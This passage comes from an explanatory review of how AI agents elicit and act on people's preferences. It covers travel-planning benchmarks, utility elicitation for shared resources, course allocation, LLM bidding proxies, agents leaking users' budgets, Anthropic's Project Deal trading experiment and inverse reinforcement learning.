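Unlike *AcCoRD*, whose tasks are artificial, *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses real requests collected from Amap, Alibaba's map service in China, between August and November 2025. Its test, TravelBench, has 500 requests that an agent can usually handle alone, 500 that call for a conversation, and 100 that it cannot fulfil with the tools and information it has. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulates the user, using a profile that the agent cannot see. The preferences in the profile come from real users, with identifying details removed.

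DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 83 out of 100 on the conversations, compared with 71 for GPT-5.1, but it recognised only 51% of the impossible requests, compared with 80% for GPT-5.1. An agent can therefore be good at talking to users and still fail to notice that a request is impossible.

The conversation scores are only indirect evidence about elicitation. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each conversation on its planning, its use of information, the clarity of the answer and the quality of the questions. None of these scores directly measures whether the final recommendation fits the hidden profile. To select the requests, Cheng and colleagues ran each one six times, using GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as agents, and classed it as needing a conversation if the agent asked a question every time. A request could meet this criterion even if the answers would not change what the agent should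 recommend.

### Several travellers in one conversation

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly. It puts an agent in a simulated group chat with people planning a trip together, such as a family or friends. Each person has a hidden list of things she must have, would prefer, would rather avoid or refuses to accept. She speaks only when the agent addresses her or when a plan violates one of her strong preferences. The agent keeps its own list for each person, and the test compares the two lists at the end, after allowing for any compromises.

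The 650 tasks contain nearly 63,000 preferences, or about 97 per group, and the conversations last at most 25 rounds, so an agent can't cover them all by asking about one at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 64% of the preferences, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max each found 31%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used its search tools nearly three times as often as GPT-5.1. Cheng and colleagues ran only GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. The measure also doesn't penalise wrong entries in the agent's list, so an agent could raise its score by guessing.

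Finding the traveller's preferences was not enough to produce a workable plan, which had to pass nine checks on matters such as transport, hotels, timing and costs. Only 8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans passed them all, and the best of the nine models reached 12%.

### When the agent already has a profile

An agent may also plan the wrong trip despite knowing what the traveller wants. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests 18 models on 153 conversations about trips in 40 Chinese cities. Each model starts with a profile of the traveller, with details such as her budget, interests, preferred pace and any difficulty with walking. During the conversation, the traveller may change her budget or add a companion, or bad weather may disrupt the plan. At each turn the model has to produce an itinerary, ask for clarification or explain that the request is impossible.

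Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best plans overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.88 for feasibility and 0.90 for meeting explicit requirements, but only 0.64 for following the preferences in the profile and 0.39 for comfort and pace. The agent already had the profile, so a failure to ask about preferences cannot explain the lower scores. It may have treated stated requirements as binding and the profile as background, or it may have tried to fit too much into each day.

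The agent also lost track of what the traveller had already told it. In conversations where her needs kept changing, its score for preserving earlier requests had dropped to 0.71 by the fourth turn. Good questions are of limited use if the answers no longer affect the plan a few turns later.

Chen and colleagues also had four language models judge how each itinerary would feel to the traveller, activity by activity. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, only 0.52. In a closer analysis of Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans, 97% caused fatigue and 99% had a problem with pace, such as too little rest. Many of these plans may well be exhausting, but a fault found in nearly every plan may also mean that the standard is too strict, since some travellers happily accept a tiring day to see more of a city.

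The scores in all four tests are for particular models and may not show the best that agents can do today. The newest models in *AcCoRD* date from late 2025, and those in *Trip+* and GroupTravelBench from the first half of 2026. None of the tests included GPT-6-Astra, which chose correctly between asking, acting and changing a requirement in more than nine out of ten cases when Li and colleagues tested it.

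### What simulated users can show

Researchers know all of a simulated traveller's preferences, so they can check exactly which ones an agent found. They can't do this with real travellers, because nobody has a complete list of a real traveller's preferences. Simulation also lets researchers give every agent the same traveller and repeat a conversation as often as they like.

That advantage is also the main weakness of *AcCoRD*, because a simulated user has all her preferences before the conversation begins, including the triggered ones, which she withholds. Real people may instead construct their preferences in response to what they see. In one example, the traveller refuses to fly with three airlines but says so only if the agent mentions the relevant information. A real person with that preference would probably answer if the agent asked which airlines she avoids. The test may therefore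 understate how much an agent can learn from a good general question.

Simulated users also break their rules, so an agent could lose marks without making a mistake. In checks on the travel tasks, GPT-5.1, which played the user, revealed a triggered preference only 75% of the times it should have. When the agent described an option that contradicted something the user had already said, the user pointed this out 78% of the time.

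The tests also leave out much of what makes elicitation difficult with people. The users never tire of questions or give up halfway, and none of the scores measures whether a real person would find the conversation annoying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can't experience the physical or emotional effects of a trip. The tests do little to check whether an agent learns what risks a traveller will take. An agent could satisfy every preference in *AcCoRD* without finding out whether the traveller would accept a 30% chance of a night at the airport for a 70% chance of arriving on time.

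### Turning preferences into numbers

Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, tested their system with real people. It divides the work between a language model, which interprets what the traveller says, and an optimiser, a program that finds the best combination of choices for a given set of numbers. In their trip planner, the traveller describes what she likes and the language model suggests places to visit. She picks the ones that interest her and sets a time limit. The model then gives each place a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits her preferences and estimates how long she would spend there. Google Maps supplies the travel times. The optimiser looks for the route that maximises

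(sum of the scores of the places visited) − 0.1 × (total time),

without exceeding the limit. If she doesn't like the result, she can add places or describe her preferences differently and run it again, much as users of the Automated Travel Assistant could criticise its flights.

The language model's scores work like a utility function, so the gaps between them matter as well as their order. Suppose the traveller has three hours left, which she could spend either at a museum with a score of 8 or at a market and a garden with scores of 5 and 4. The optimiser picks the market and garden, for a total of 9. If the museum's score had been 10, the ranking of the three places would be the same, but the optimiser would pick the museum. The traveller never said how much better the museum was, so in effect the language model's scores determined the choice.

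Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one place doesn't depend on the others. A traveller in Sun and colleagues' study mentioned a general interest in museums, and an AI tool planned four museum visits in three days, which he thought was too many. LAPPI's formula could produce a similar plan, because it gives a fourth museum the same score as if it were the only one. To avoid this, the system would need a term for combinations of places, as in a utility function with generalized additive independence.

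Twelve people each planned three one-day walking trips in cities they had never visited, with 20 minutes for each plan. For one trip they used the LAPPI planner with GPT-4, and for another they used a version of LAPPI in which two copies of GPT-4 suggested places. For the third they used Google Maps, a spreadsheet and, if they wished, Google Search and ChatGPT. All 24 LAPPI plans kept within the time limit, but four of the 12 plans made with the ordinary tools ran over it.

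The participants found planning easier and more efficient with LAPPI and were more confident that their plans were good. They also thought its suggested places reflected their preferences better. But their ratings of how well the finished plans reflected their preferences did not differ significantly between LAPPI and the ordinary tools. With only 12 people, Kuroki and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the extra confidence may have come from the efficient routes and the saved effort rather than from a better match with what the participants wanted.

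In a separate comparison, the optimiser found routes with an average total score of about 38, while the routes GPT-4 planned from the same numbers averaged 28. The optimiser was better at finding high-scoring routes, but the participants may not have preferred them, because the scores were the language model's estimates of their preferences.

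## What changes when resources are shared among several users?

A system that books a trip for one traveller only has to learn her utility function. If several users want part of the same resource, whatever one gets is unavailable to the others, so the system has to compare what each would gain.

In the simplest case, the users sharing the resources are all programs. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) studies a data centre that divides its computing capacity among several workload managers, programs that run services for groups of clients. Clients pay more when the services respond quickly. A manager's utility for a share of the capacity is the highest revenue it could expect to earn with that share. A central program, the provisioner, looks for the division with the highest total revenue.

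The provisioner could treat this as an ordinary optimisation problem if it had every manager's utility curve, but the curves usually have no simple formula. To calculate its utility at a single share, a manager has to find the best use of that share for its current clients. This can take both optimisation and simulation, and the result goes out of date as demand changes. The provisioner therefore asks each manager for its utility at only a few shares. The "user" here is a program whose answers are exact and don't depend on the wording or number of questions, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation the answers require.

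### What a few points on a curve can show

Extra capacity never reduces a manager's revenue, because the manager can leave it idle. This makes even a few points informative. If the provisioner has asked about two shares, the manager's revenue at any share between them must lie between the two answers. Suppose two managers have each reported their hourly revenue at three points.

| Share of the capacity | Manager A | Manager B |
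|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $40 | $60 |
| All | $90 | $80 |

An even split earns $100 for certain. But A's revenue could jump from $40 to $90 as soon as A has more than half the capacity, and B could still earn $60 with slightly less than half. Giving A slightly more than half could therefore earn as much as $150, so the even split has a maximum regret of $50. Every other division has a higher maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule picks the even split.

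To calculate the maximum regret of a division, the provisioner assumes that each manager's revenue stays at its lower limit up to the share the manager would get, then jumps to its upper limit. These revenue curves are the worst case whatever the rival division is, so a single integer program can find the strongest rival.

If the regret is too high, the provisioner asks each manager for another point. Under the rule that worked best, the provisioner compares the range that contains the manager's share in the current division with the range that contains it in the strongest rival division. It then asks about the midpoint of the larger range, counting both capacity and revenue. In the example, the provisioner asks A what three-quarters of the capacity would earn and B what a quarter would earn. If the answers are $45 and $20, giving A slightly more than half could earn at most $105. The strongest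 rival now gives B slightly more than half and could earn $120, so the two answers cut the maximum regret from $50 to $20.

If each manager earns almost nothing until its share reaches a critical level, and then earns its maximum, the provisioner may be unable to find a good allocation by asking questions. In some cases, no finite number of questions brings the minimax regret below half of the largest manager's full revenue, whatever rule is used to choose them. The provisioner can avoid this problem if it hands out capacity in fixed units, or if there is a limit on how steeply revenue can rise.

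Boutilier, Das and colleagues ran simulations with three and four managers. In typical runs, minimax regret fell roughly exponentially under their rule, and much more slowly when the provisioner asked random questions or halved every range. With more than four managers, the provisioner's calculations became impractical beyond about 15 questions per manager. In *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing*, Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005) introduced a significantly faster algorithm and new rules that found near-optimal divisions from very little utility information. They compared these rules with Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that is easier to run because it doesn't calculate regret.

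The data centre is also an easy case because it has only one resource to divide, all the revenue goes to the same organisation, and no manager has a reason to exaggerate. People who share resources often have none of these advantages.

### Why bundles are harder

People may want combinations of goods whose values depend on each other, such as a camera and a lens that fits it. With m goods there are 2^m possible bundles, including the empty one, so 30 goods make more than a billion. Even though most bundles probably aren't part of the best allocation, in the worst case partial elicitation still requires at least as much communication as a full description of one person's values, as Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*.

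Their theorem applies to goods that can't be split. Each person can value bundles in any way, as long as adding a good never makes a bundle worse. Any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation, meaning one with the highest total value, must sometimes reveal at least 2^m − 1 numbers, one for every nonempty bundle of the m goods. These numbers act as prices that prove the allocation is efficient, because each person's bundle is the best deal for her at those prices. The count assumes that a procedure can't encode several numbers in the digits of one.

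The proof uses pairs of people whose values add up to the same total however the goods are divided between them. Suppose the first person values the camera at 6, the lens at 1 and both together at 10. The second person values each bundle at whatever the first would lose by giving it up if she had both goods, so the second values the camera at 9 (10 − 1), the lens at 4 (10 − 6) and both at 10. Every division then has a total value of 10.

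If a procedure could manage with less information, the conversation would sometimes be identical for two different pairs of this kind. Let v and w be the values of the first person in each pair. What people say depends only on their own values and on what they have heard, so the conversation would also be the same if the two pairs exchanged partners. The procedure would then have to give the first person the same bundle S in both mixed pairs. When the person with values v has the other pair's partner, the total value is

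w(all goods) + [v(S) − w(S)],

so an efficient S makes the difference in brackets as large as possible. In the other mixed pair, the total is

v(all goods) − [v(S) − w(S)],

so an efficient S makes the same difference as small as possible. One bundle can do both only if the difference is equal for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so it would have to be zero for all of them, and v and w would not be different after all.

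This argument holds whichever questions the procedure asks and in whatever order, even when everyone tells the truth.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. With two people, selling all the goods as a single lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the maximum total value. To guarantee more than half with 40 goods, the two would have to send at least 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing. For some probability distributions over people's values, even a better average result requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods, though Nisan and Segal don't claim that those distributions are realistic.

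Knowing that preferences have a simpler form makes the designer's task much easier, and can help more than finding better questions. If all the goods are identical and people care only about how many they get, a close approximation to the optimum takes very little communication. The same is true of a single divisible resource, such as computing capacity, if its value doesn't rise too abruptly. If the goods are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per good is enough. If they meet only the weaker condition that each good adds less value the more a person already has, finding the exact optimum is still exponentially hard, but offering the goods one at a time and giving each to whoever gains most from it guarantees at least half the optimal value.

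### Can students describe a schedule's value?

The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania limits which preferences students can report when it allocates courses. Students give a value to each course and can add a bonus or penalty for taking two particular courses together. A schedule's value is the sum of the numbers that apply to it, so students are reporting a utility function with generalized additive independence (GAI) in which no group has more than two courses. For 25 courses, a student would enter at most 25 values and 300 adjustments instead of values for 33 million bundles. The system gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices at which their best affordable schedules approximately fill the available places.

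Before Wharton adopted this system, *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) tested whether students could describe their preferences well enough for it to work. Each student chose between pairs of schedules so that the new system could be compared with the old one, an auction in which students bid points for courses. Students generally preferred their schedules under the new system and envied other students' schedules less. But reporting mistakes made the system's results meaningfully worse. Students had more trouble reporting cardinal information, such as how much more they wanted one course than another, than reporting which one they preferred.

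The experiment helped persuade Wharton to switch. It shows that the students' reports were accurate enough to improve on the points auction, though not necessarily to find the best possible schedules. The experiment also used choices as its measure, and choices can contain mistakes or depend on how the researchers presented the schedules.

### Language models that bid for people

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to guess most of the answers. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) ran simulated auctions in which each bidder had a proxy, a program that learned about her preferences and bid for her. The proxies reported values for some bundles, and the auctioneer used these values to calculate an allocation and prices. If a bidder preferred a different bundle at those prices, her proxy updated its report and the auctioneer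 recalculated.

A classical proxy asks the bidder which bundle she would prefer at the current prices and how much she values it, then finds out which goods she could give up without losing value. Huang and colleagues compared it with proxies built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They ran nine auctions, each with three bidders and six goods, such as jams or electric scooters. The table shows how many exchanges between bidder and proxy it took to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

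| Type of proxy | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| Language model also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
| Language model also starts with an open question | 2 |

Choosing the questions with a language model made little difference on its own. The proxies needed fewer exchanges because they guessed bidders' values, much as a prior over utilities lets a system act before it has asked about everything. Guesses that are too high can make a bidder overpay, so the proxies reduced each guess by a quarter. Guessing was less useful for learning values exactly. A hybrid proxy that switched to classical questions after ten rounds took about ten more exchanges than the classical proxy to get every value right.

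These results are consistent with Nisan and Segal's theorem, which is about the worst case. Six goods make only 64 bundles, and a language model can reasonably guess that someone who buys an iPad would like a compatible pencil. A bidder with unusual tastes would probably benefit less.

The two-exchange figure may also be too optimistic for people with ordinary tastes, because GPT-4o mini also simulated the bidders, using descriptions it had written. It may be better at predicting the answers of a copy of itself than those of a person. Huang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave similar values when it read the same descriptions, but this shows only that the two models interpreted the descriptions similarly. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model can also improve the allocation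 of bundles such as course schedules while reducing participants' effort, but this study used simulated users too.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Even complete and accurate utility functions would not determine who should get a shared resource. Suppose the traveller with a dinner and the traveller with a job interview both want the last seat on a punctual flight, and whoever doesn't get it will arrive late. Their utilities for a late arrival are 0.85 and 0.45, so the seat is worth 0.15 to the first traveller and 0.55 to the second. An agent that maximizes total utility would give it to the traveller with the interview.

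That may be the right decision, but the numbers don't establish it, because each traveller has her own scale. If arriving on time instead of being stranded overnight mattered four times as much to the diner as to the candidate, the seat would be worth 0.60 to the diner on the candidate's scale, and the diner should get it. Asking the travellers about more gambles would not reveal this factor, because each gamble compares outcomes for only one person.

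The data centre avoids the problem because its managers measure utility as revenue for the same organisation. Boutilier, Das and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the managers' utilities are comparable, which they consider generally acceptable when the managers cooperate. Nisan and Segal also measure values in money, and justify adding them up on the grounds that users can compensate each other. If the diner would pay $300 for the seat and the candidate, who is out of work, would pay only $60, the total is higher when the diner gets it. If the diner also pays the candidate $100, both are better off than if the candidate had taken the seat. But without a payment, adding up dollar values may simply favour whoever has more money.

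Wharton's course system instead gives students roughly equal budgets and doesn't add up their utilities, so each student's numbers only have to be right relative to that student's other numbers. Equal budgets still reflect a judgment about fairness, which the school could not derive from the students' utility functions. An agent planning a trip for a group of friends has to make a similar judgment when they disagree, even if it knows all their preferences.

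### Reasons to exaggerate

Once reports determine who gets what, people may gain by misreporting. If the agent gives the seat to whoever claims to value it more and charges nothing, the candidate can claim it is worth $400.

When payments are possible, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme ensures that neither traveller can gain by lying about the seat's value. Each person pays the amount by which her presence reduces the total value that the others receive. If both travellers are honest, the diner gets the seat and pays $60, because that is what it would have been worth to the candidate. She would still pay $60 if she claimed to value it at $1,000. If the candidate won by claiming $400, the price would be $300 for a seat the candidate values at $60.

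Nisan and Segal show that, with n people, working out these payments multiplies the necessary communication by at most n + 1. But honesty is guaranteed to be each person's best strategy only if the system finds an efficient allocation. If the allocation is only approximately efficient, as it often will be with partial elicitation, a person's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others. The scheme also requires real payments, which would be inappropriate among friends or when allocating places on a course.

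Huang and colleagues assume that bidders in their auctions are honest with their proxies. They suggest that ordinary language may discourage manipulation because it is hard to define which false statements would be profitable. That hypothesis still needs testing, and some manipulations seem easy. A bidder could falsely tell her proxy that she is desperate for the strawberry jam without working out the best possible lie.

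### When the agent gives its user away

Honesty can also cost a user money if the information reaches a seller. Someone who would pay up to $200 for headphones that cost $150 gains $50 by buying them, but a seller who knew her limit could charge her nearly $200.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether an agent's conversation with a seller reveals how much its user would pay. The agent shopped for wireless headphones in a simulated store with five models, priced from $50 to $400. In half of the 720 conversations, the agent had a dollar budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. In the other half, it had only a description of the buyer, such as a graduate student who needs headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers had matched each description to a spending limit between $50 and $500 but did not tell the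 agent what it was. Another copy of the language model then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's limit.

| What the buyer's agent had | Rise in the estimate for each extra $1 in the true limit | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A secret budget | $0.21 | $92 |
| A description of the buyer | $1.00 | $48 |

The agents protected the secret budgets fairly well but revealed the spending limits of the buyers they only had descriptions of. An agent shopping for the student asked whether a better model was worth another $40, which an agent shopping for the audiophile would have had little reason to ask. Removing details such as the buyer's occupation from the conversations hardly reduced the effect, and the estimate still rose by $0.93 for each extra dollar. Telling the agent not to talk about money is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because the agent reveals the information through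 the questions it asks for the user.

The researchers assigned the "true limits" themselves, so the test shows that a model can recover the spending level they had in mind, not what a real student would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, which may have made the conversations easier for it to interpret. The seller never saw the estimates, so it could not use them to raise a price. The risk is still serious for elicitation, because the information that helps an agent choose well can also help a seller charge more. Alavi and Nozari suggest hiding the user behind an intermediary, rotating between different profiles, or pooling several users' requests, but each would make the agent's service less personal.

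### Sixty-nine people and a second snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and each person had $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

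One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had learned enough to find a snowboard he liked, but it didn't know that he had one. This is a small example of the bundle problem, because a snowboard's value to him depends on what else he owns. Asking him one question before the purchase would have prevented the mistake. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents without any human involvement.

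The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a noticeable difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another version.

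The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

These ratings show that most participants found the results acceptable, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They don't show how well the agents understood what people wanted:

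- Nobody measured what the same people would have achieved by trading for themselves or by answering one more question, so they had no better result to compare with.
- An average fairness rating near 4 could include many unfair deals, if some favoured the buyer and others the seller.
- Participants rated the deals before they exchanged the goods, so a buyer could not yet have been disappointed by what he received.
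- Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and all of them were volunteers from the company that made the agents.

The price differences don't measure the quality of the allocation either. If a buyer pays $27 more for a bike, the seller gains $27 and the bike still goes to the same person. To judge the allocation, Anthropic would have needed to know whether each item went to someone who valued it more than its owner did. The asking prices are only a rough guide to this, since people often ask for more than they would accept.

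### Advice, coaching or delegation?

Researchers can measure these gains exactly if they assign the values themselves. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips with private values and earned money by trading for chips that were worth more to her. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

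- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also ignore the help and decide for themselves. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no help.

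Groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the advisor. However, even the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by what players did with the model's suggestions. Players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored good proposals and returned to cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip. In the advisor games, accepted trades that started with the AI created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for those that people proposed alone. In the delegate games, accepted trades that people proposed alone averaged 3.11. Zhu and colleagues attribute this higher gain to the delegates'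 offers improving the market for everyone.

Time pressure may account for part of the difference. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. That left less time to consider an advisor's recommendation, whereas a delegate needed no further input. Depending on the game, 28% to 38% of players also never used the model's help.

The game also doesn't test whether an agent can learn what its user wants, the problem that led to the second snowboard. Each chip had a known value, so the model did not have to find out the player's preferences, and a player who overruled it was usually giving up money. In a real market, a user who overrules her agent may be correcting a mistake about what she wants. The delegate's advantage in this game is therefore weak evidence for letting an agent trade alone after a ten-minute interview. As a compromise, Zhu and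 colleagues suggest that the agent act by default, but only after the user has had a short time to veto its decision. The employee in Project Deal could then have told his agent that he already had the snowboard.

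## Can instructions, past choices or a language model's guess replace questions?

The agent that bought a second snowboard in Project Deal could have avoided its mistake without asking its user anything. He could have written in his instructions that he already had one. His past purchases might have shown it, or a language model might have guessed that someone with such definite tastes in snowboards probably owned one. Any of these would have taken him less effort than a longer interview.

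Instructions can replace many questions at once. Suppose a traveller writes that she wants an aisle seat and the near airport. If she means this strictly, only four of the six flight attributes are still open, and the number of possible flights falls from 15,625 to 625. With an additive utility function, full elicitation then takes 75 gambles instead of 115. She can also mention things no designer would have thought to ask about, but she may leave out others that matter to her. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

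Using past choices takes no extra effort from the user, and they reflect tastes she may never have put into words. Sometimes they are as informative as answers to questions. If she once booked flight A, which was certain to arrive late, over flight B, which had a 70% chance of arriving on time, the system learns as much about her utility for a late arrival, u, as it would from asking her about a gamble at 0.7. But the flights available to her weren't selected to reveal u. If B had been so punctual that every traveller would choose it, the system would have learned nothing from her booking.

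### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang compared the two substitutes directly. In early 2026 they recruited American adults online and had each make 13 choices between two money lotteries. Each subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar problems on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents. Their bonuses could depend on any of these choices, including the agents', so they had a reason to write clearly.

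The analysis covers 267 subjects. For each one, a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another copy received the written prompt.

| What the agent or model had | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
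| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

Two choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the subject's own prompt, if they came from harder problems or from problems designed to reveal the pattern that Allais found. The difference in accuracy between choices and prompts was small but statistically significant. Much of the accuracy didn't depend on knowing the individual, since an agent that knew nothing about the subject was right 65% of the time and the full set of choices added only nine percentage points.

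Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" much more often, while the subjects more often wrote "highest" and "chance". Ellis and Huang conclude that people's prompts did worse mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. The subjects could see the same choices as Claude, so in principle they could have written equally useful prompts. But Claude's prompts were summaries of past choices, so they don't show that instructions could do as well without such choices. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the prompts. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led to only 71% accuracy, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's.

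Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among subjects who showed no Allais-type pattern, the two methods did not differ significantly. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of prompts by 4.1 points and of choices by only 2.6. One possible reason is that a person whose choices fit expected utility needs to describe only her attitude to risk, while someone who also gives special weight to certainty would have to describe that too, and may not be aware of it.

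Subjects were poor judges of which agent served them better. Each had to pick one of the two to act for them, and 82% picked one they expected to do at least as well as the other. Excluding ties, only 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly different from chance. Giving an agent both kinds of information doesn't solve the problem either, because it must then decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

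These results are weak evidence of how many past choices an agent would need to book a trip. A money lottery has one attribute, and the economic model did as well as Claude with a single number for each subject's attitude to risk, plus an allowance for errors. Two well-chosen answers can narrow that number down considerably, but they cannot determine the 23 unknowns of even an additive utility function for flights. Instructions might work better for flights than for lotteries, since "no stopovers" is easier to write than an attitude to risk, but Ellis and Huang suspect that people find it harder to state their preferences precisely when decisions have more dimensions. Their measure also counts every wrong prediction equally, whether the subject was almost indifferent or cared a great deal.

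### What behaviour leaves open

More past choices would help, but some ambiguity would remain even if the system could watch a person forever. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone wants from what she does. Researchers describe her wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation and serves as a utility function over a long series of decisions.

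*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) examines which reward functions would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. There are usually a great many, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation and the person never makes a mistake. A function that gives the same number to everything is always one of them, because it makes every action equally good. For the traveller who always books flight A over flight B, a u of 0.71 explains her bookings as well as 0.8 or 0.9 does.

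Ng and Russell suggest choosing the function under which her choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If u lies between 0.4 and 0.9, that rule gives 0.9, where flight A's advantage is largest. The rule is convenient, but it provides no evidence that her u is 0.9. If her u is really 0.75 and B's chance of arriving on time rises to 0.8, a system that uses 0.9 will keep booking A, and she will lose 0.05 in expected utility each time.

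Inconsistent behaviour can actually reveal more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who chooses better options more often but not always. For a single choice between the two flights, their formula becomes

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(u − 0.7) / λ],

where λ measures how random her choices are. If she books A 73% of the time and λ is 0.1, her u must be 0.8. If λ is 0.05, the same bookings mean that u is 0.75, so the observer has to know λ already.

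Choices with later consequences add another ambiguity. A traveller who always changes planes in Singapore may enjoy the stopover, or she may put up with it to earn loyalty points to spend next year. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in one setting cannot distinguish these explanations, because some reward function fits her behaviour perfectly whatever value the observer assumes for each future situation. If the observer also sees how she behaves in a sufficiently different setting, or when she gives a different weight to the future, the reward function is determined except for a constant that affects no decision. For example, if the airline ends its loyalty scheme and she still changes in Singapore, the points were not her only reason.

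An agent can gather such evidence while it works. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) introduced a version of the problem in which the agent acts for a person in one task after another, and she shows it what she would have done whenever its choice surprises her. She doesn't have to answer questions in advance, but the agent learns only after making a mistake. That may be acceptable for a weekly grocery order, but much less so for a nonrefundable ticket.

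### When nobody knows how rational she is

So far the observer has known how the person's wants lead to her actions, either because she always picks the best option or because her errors follow a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split behaviour π into a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases:

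p(R) = π.

If the observer knows nothing about p, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Here are three explanations for a traveller who always books flight A:

- She likes A best, and she picks what she likes best.
- She likes A least, and she picks what she likes least.
- She doesn't care which flight she takes, and books A out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same bookings. Observing her in a new setting helped with the Singapore stopover, but it may not help here, because similar explanations will fit whatever she does there. An agent that picks one of them could serve her very badly. Whatever the agent does, its regret will be at least half of the largest regret possible under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

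Preferring the simplest explanation favours the three crude ones above over a sensible account of her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that already describes everything she does needs only a few more lines to produce any of the crude explanations, but many more to produce a sensible account, which has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. A sensible account is also about as simple as its exact opposite, in which she wants the reverse and plans in reverse, because turning one into the other takes almost no extra code. Simplicity therefore can't be used to choose between them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are complex.

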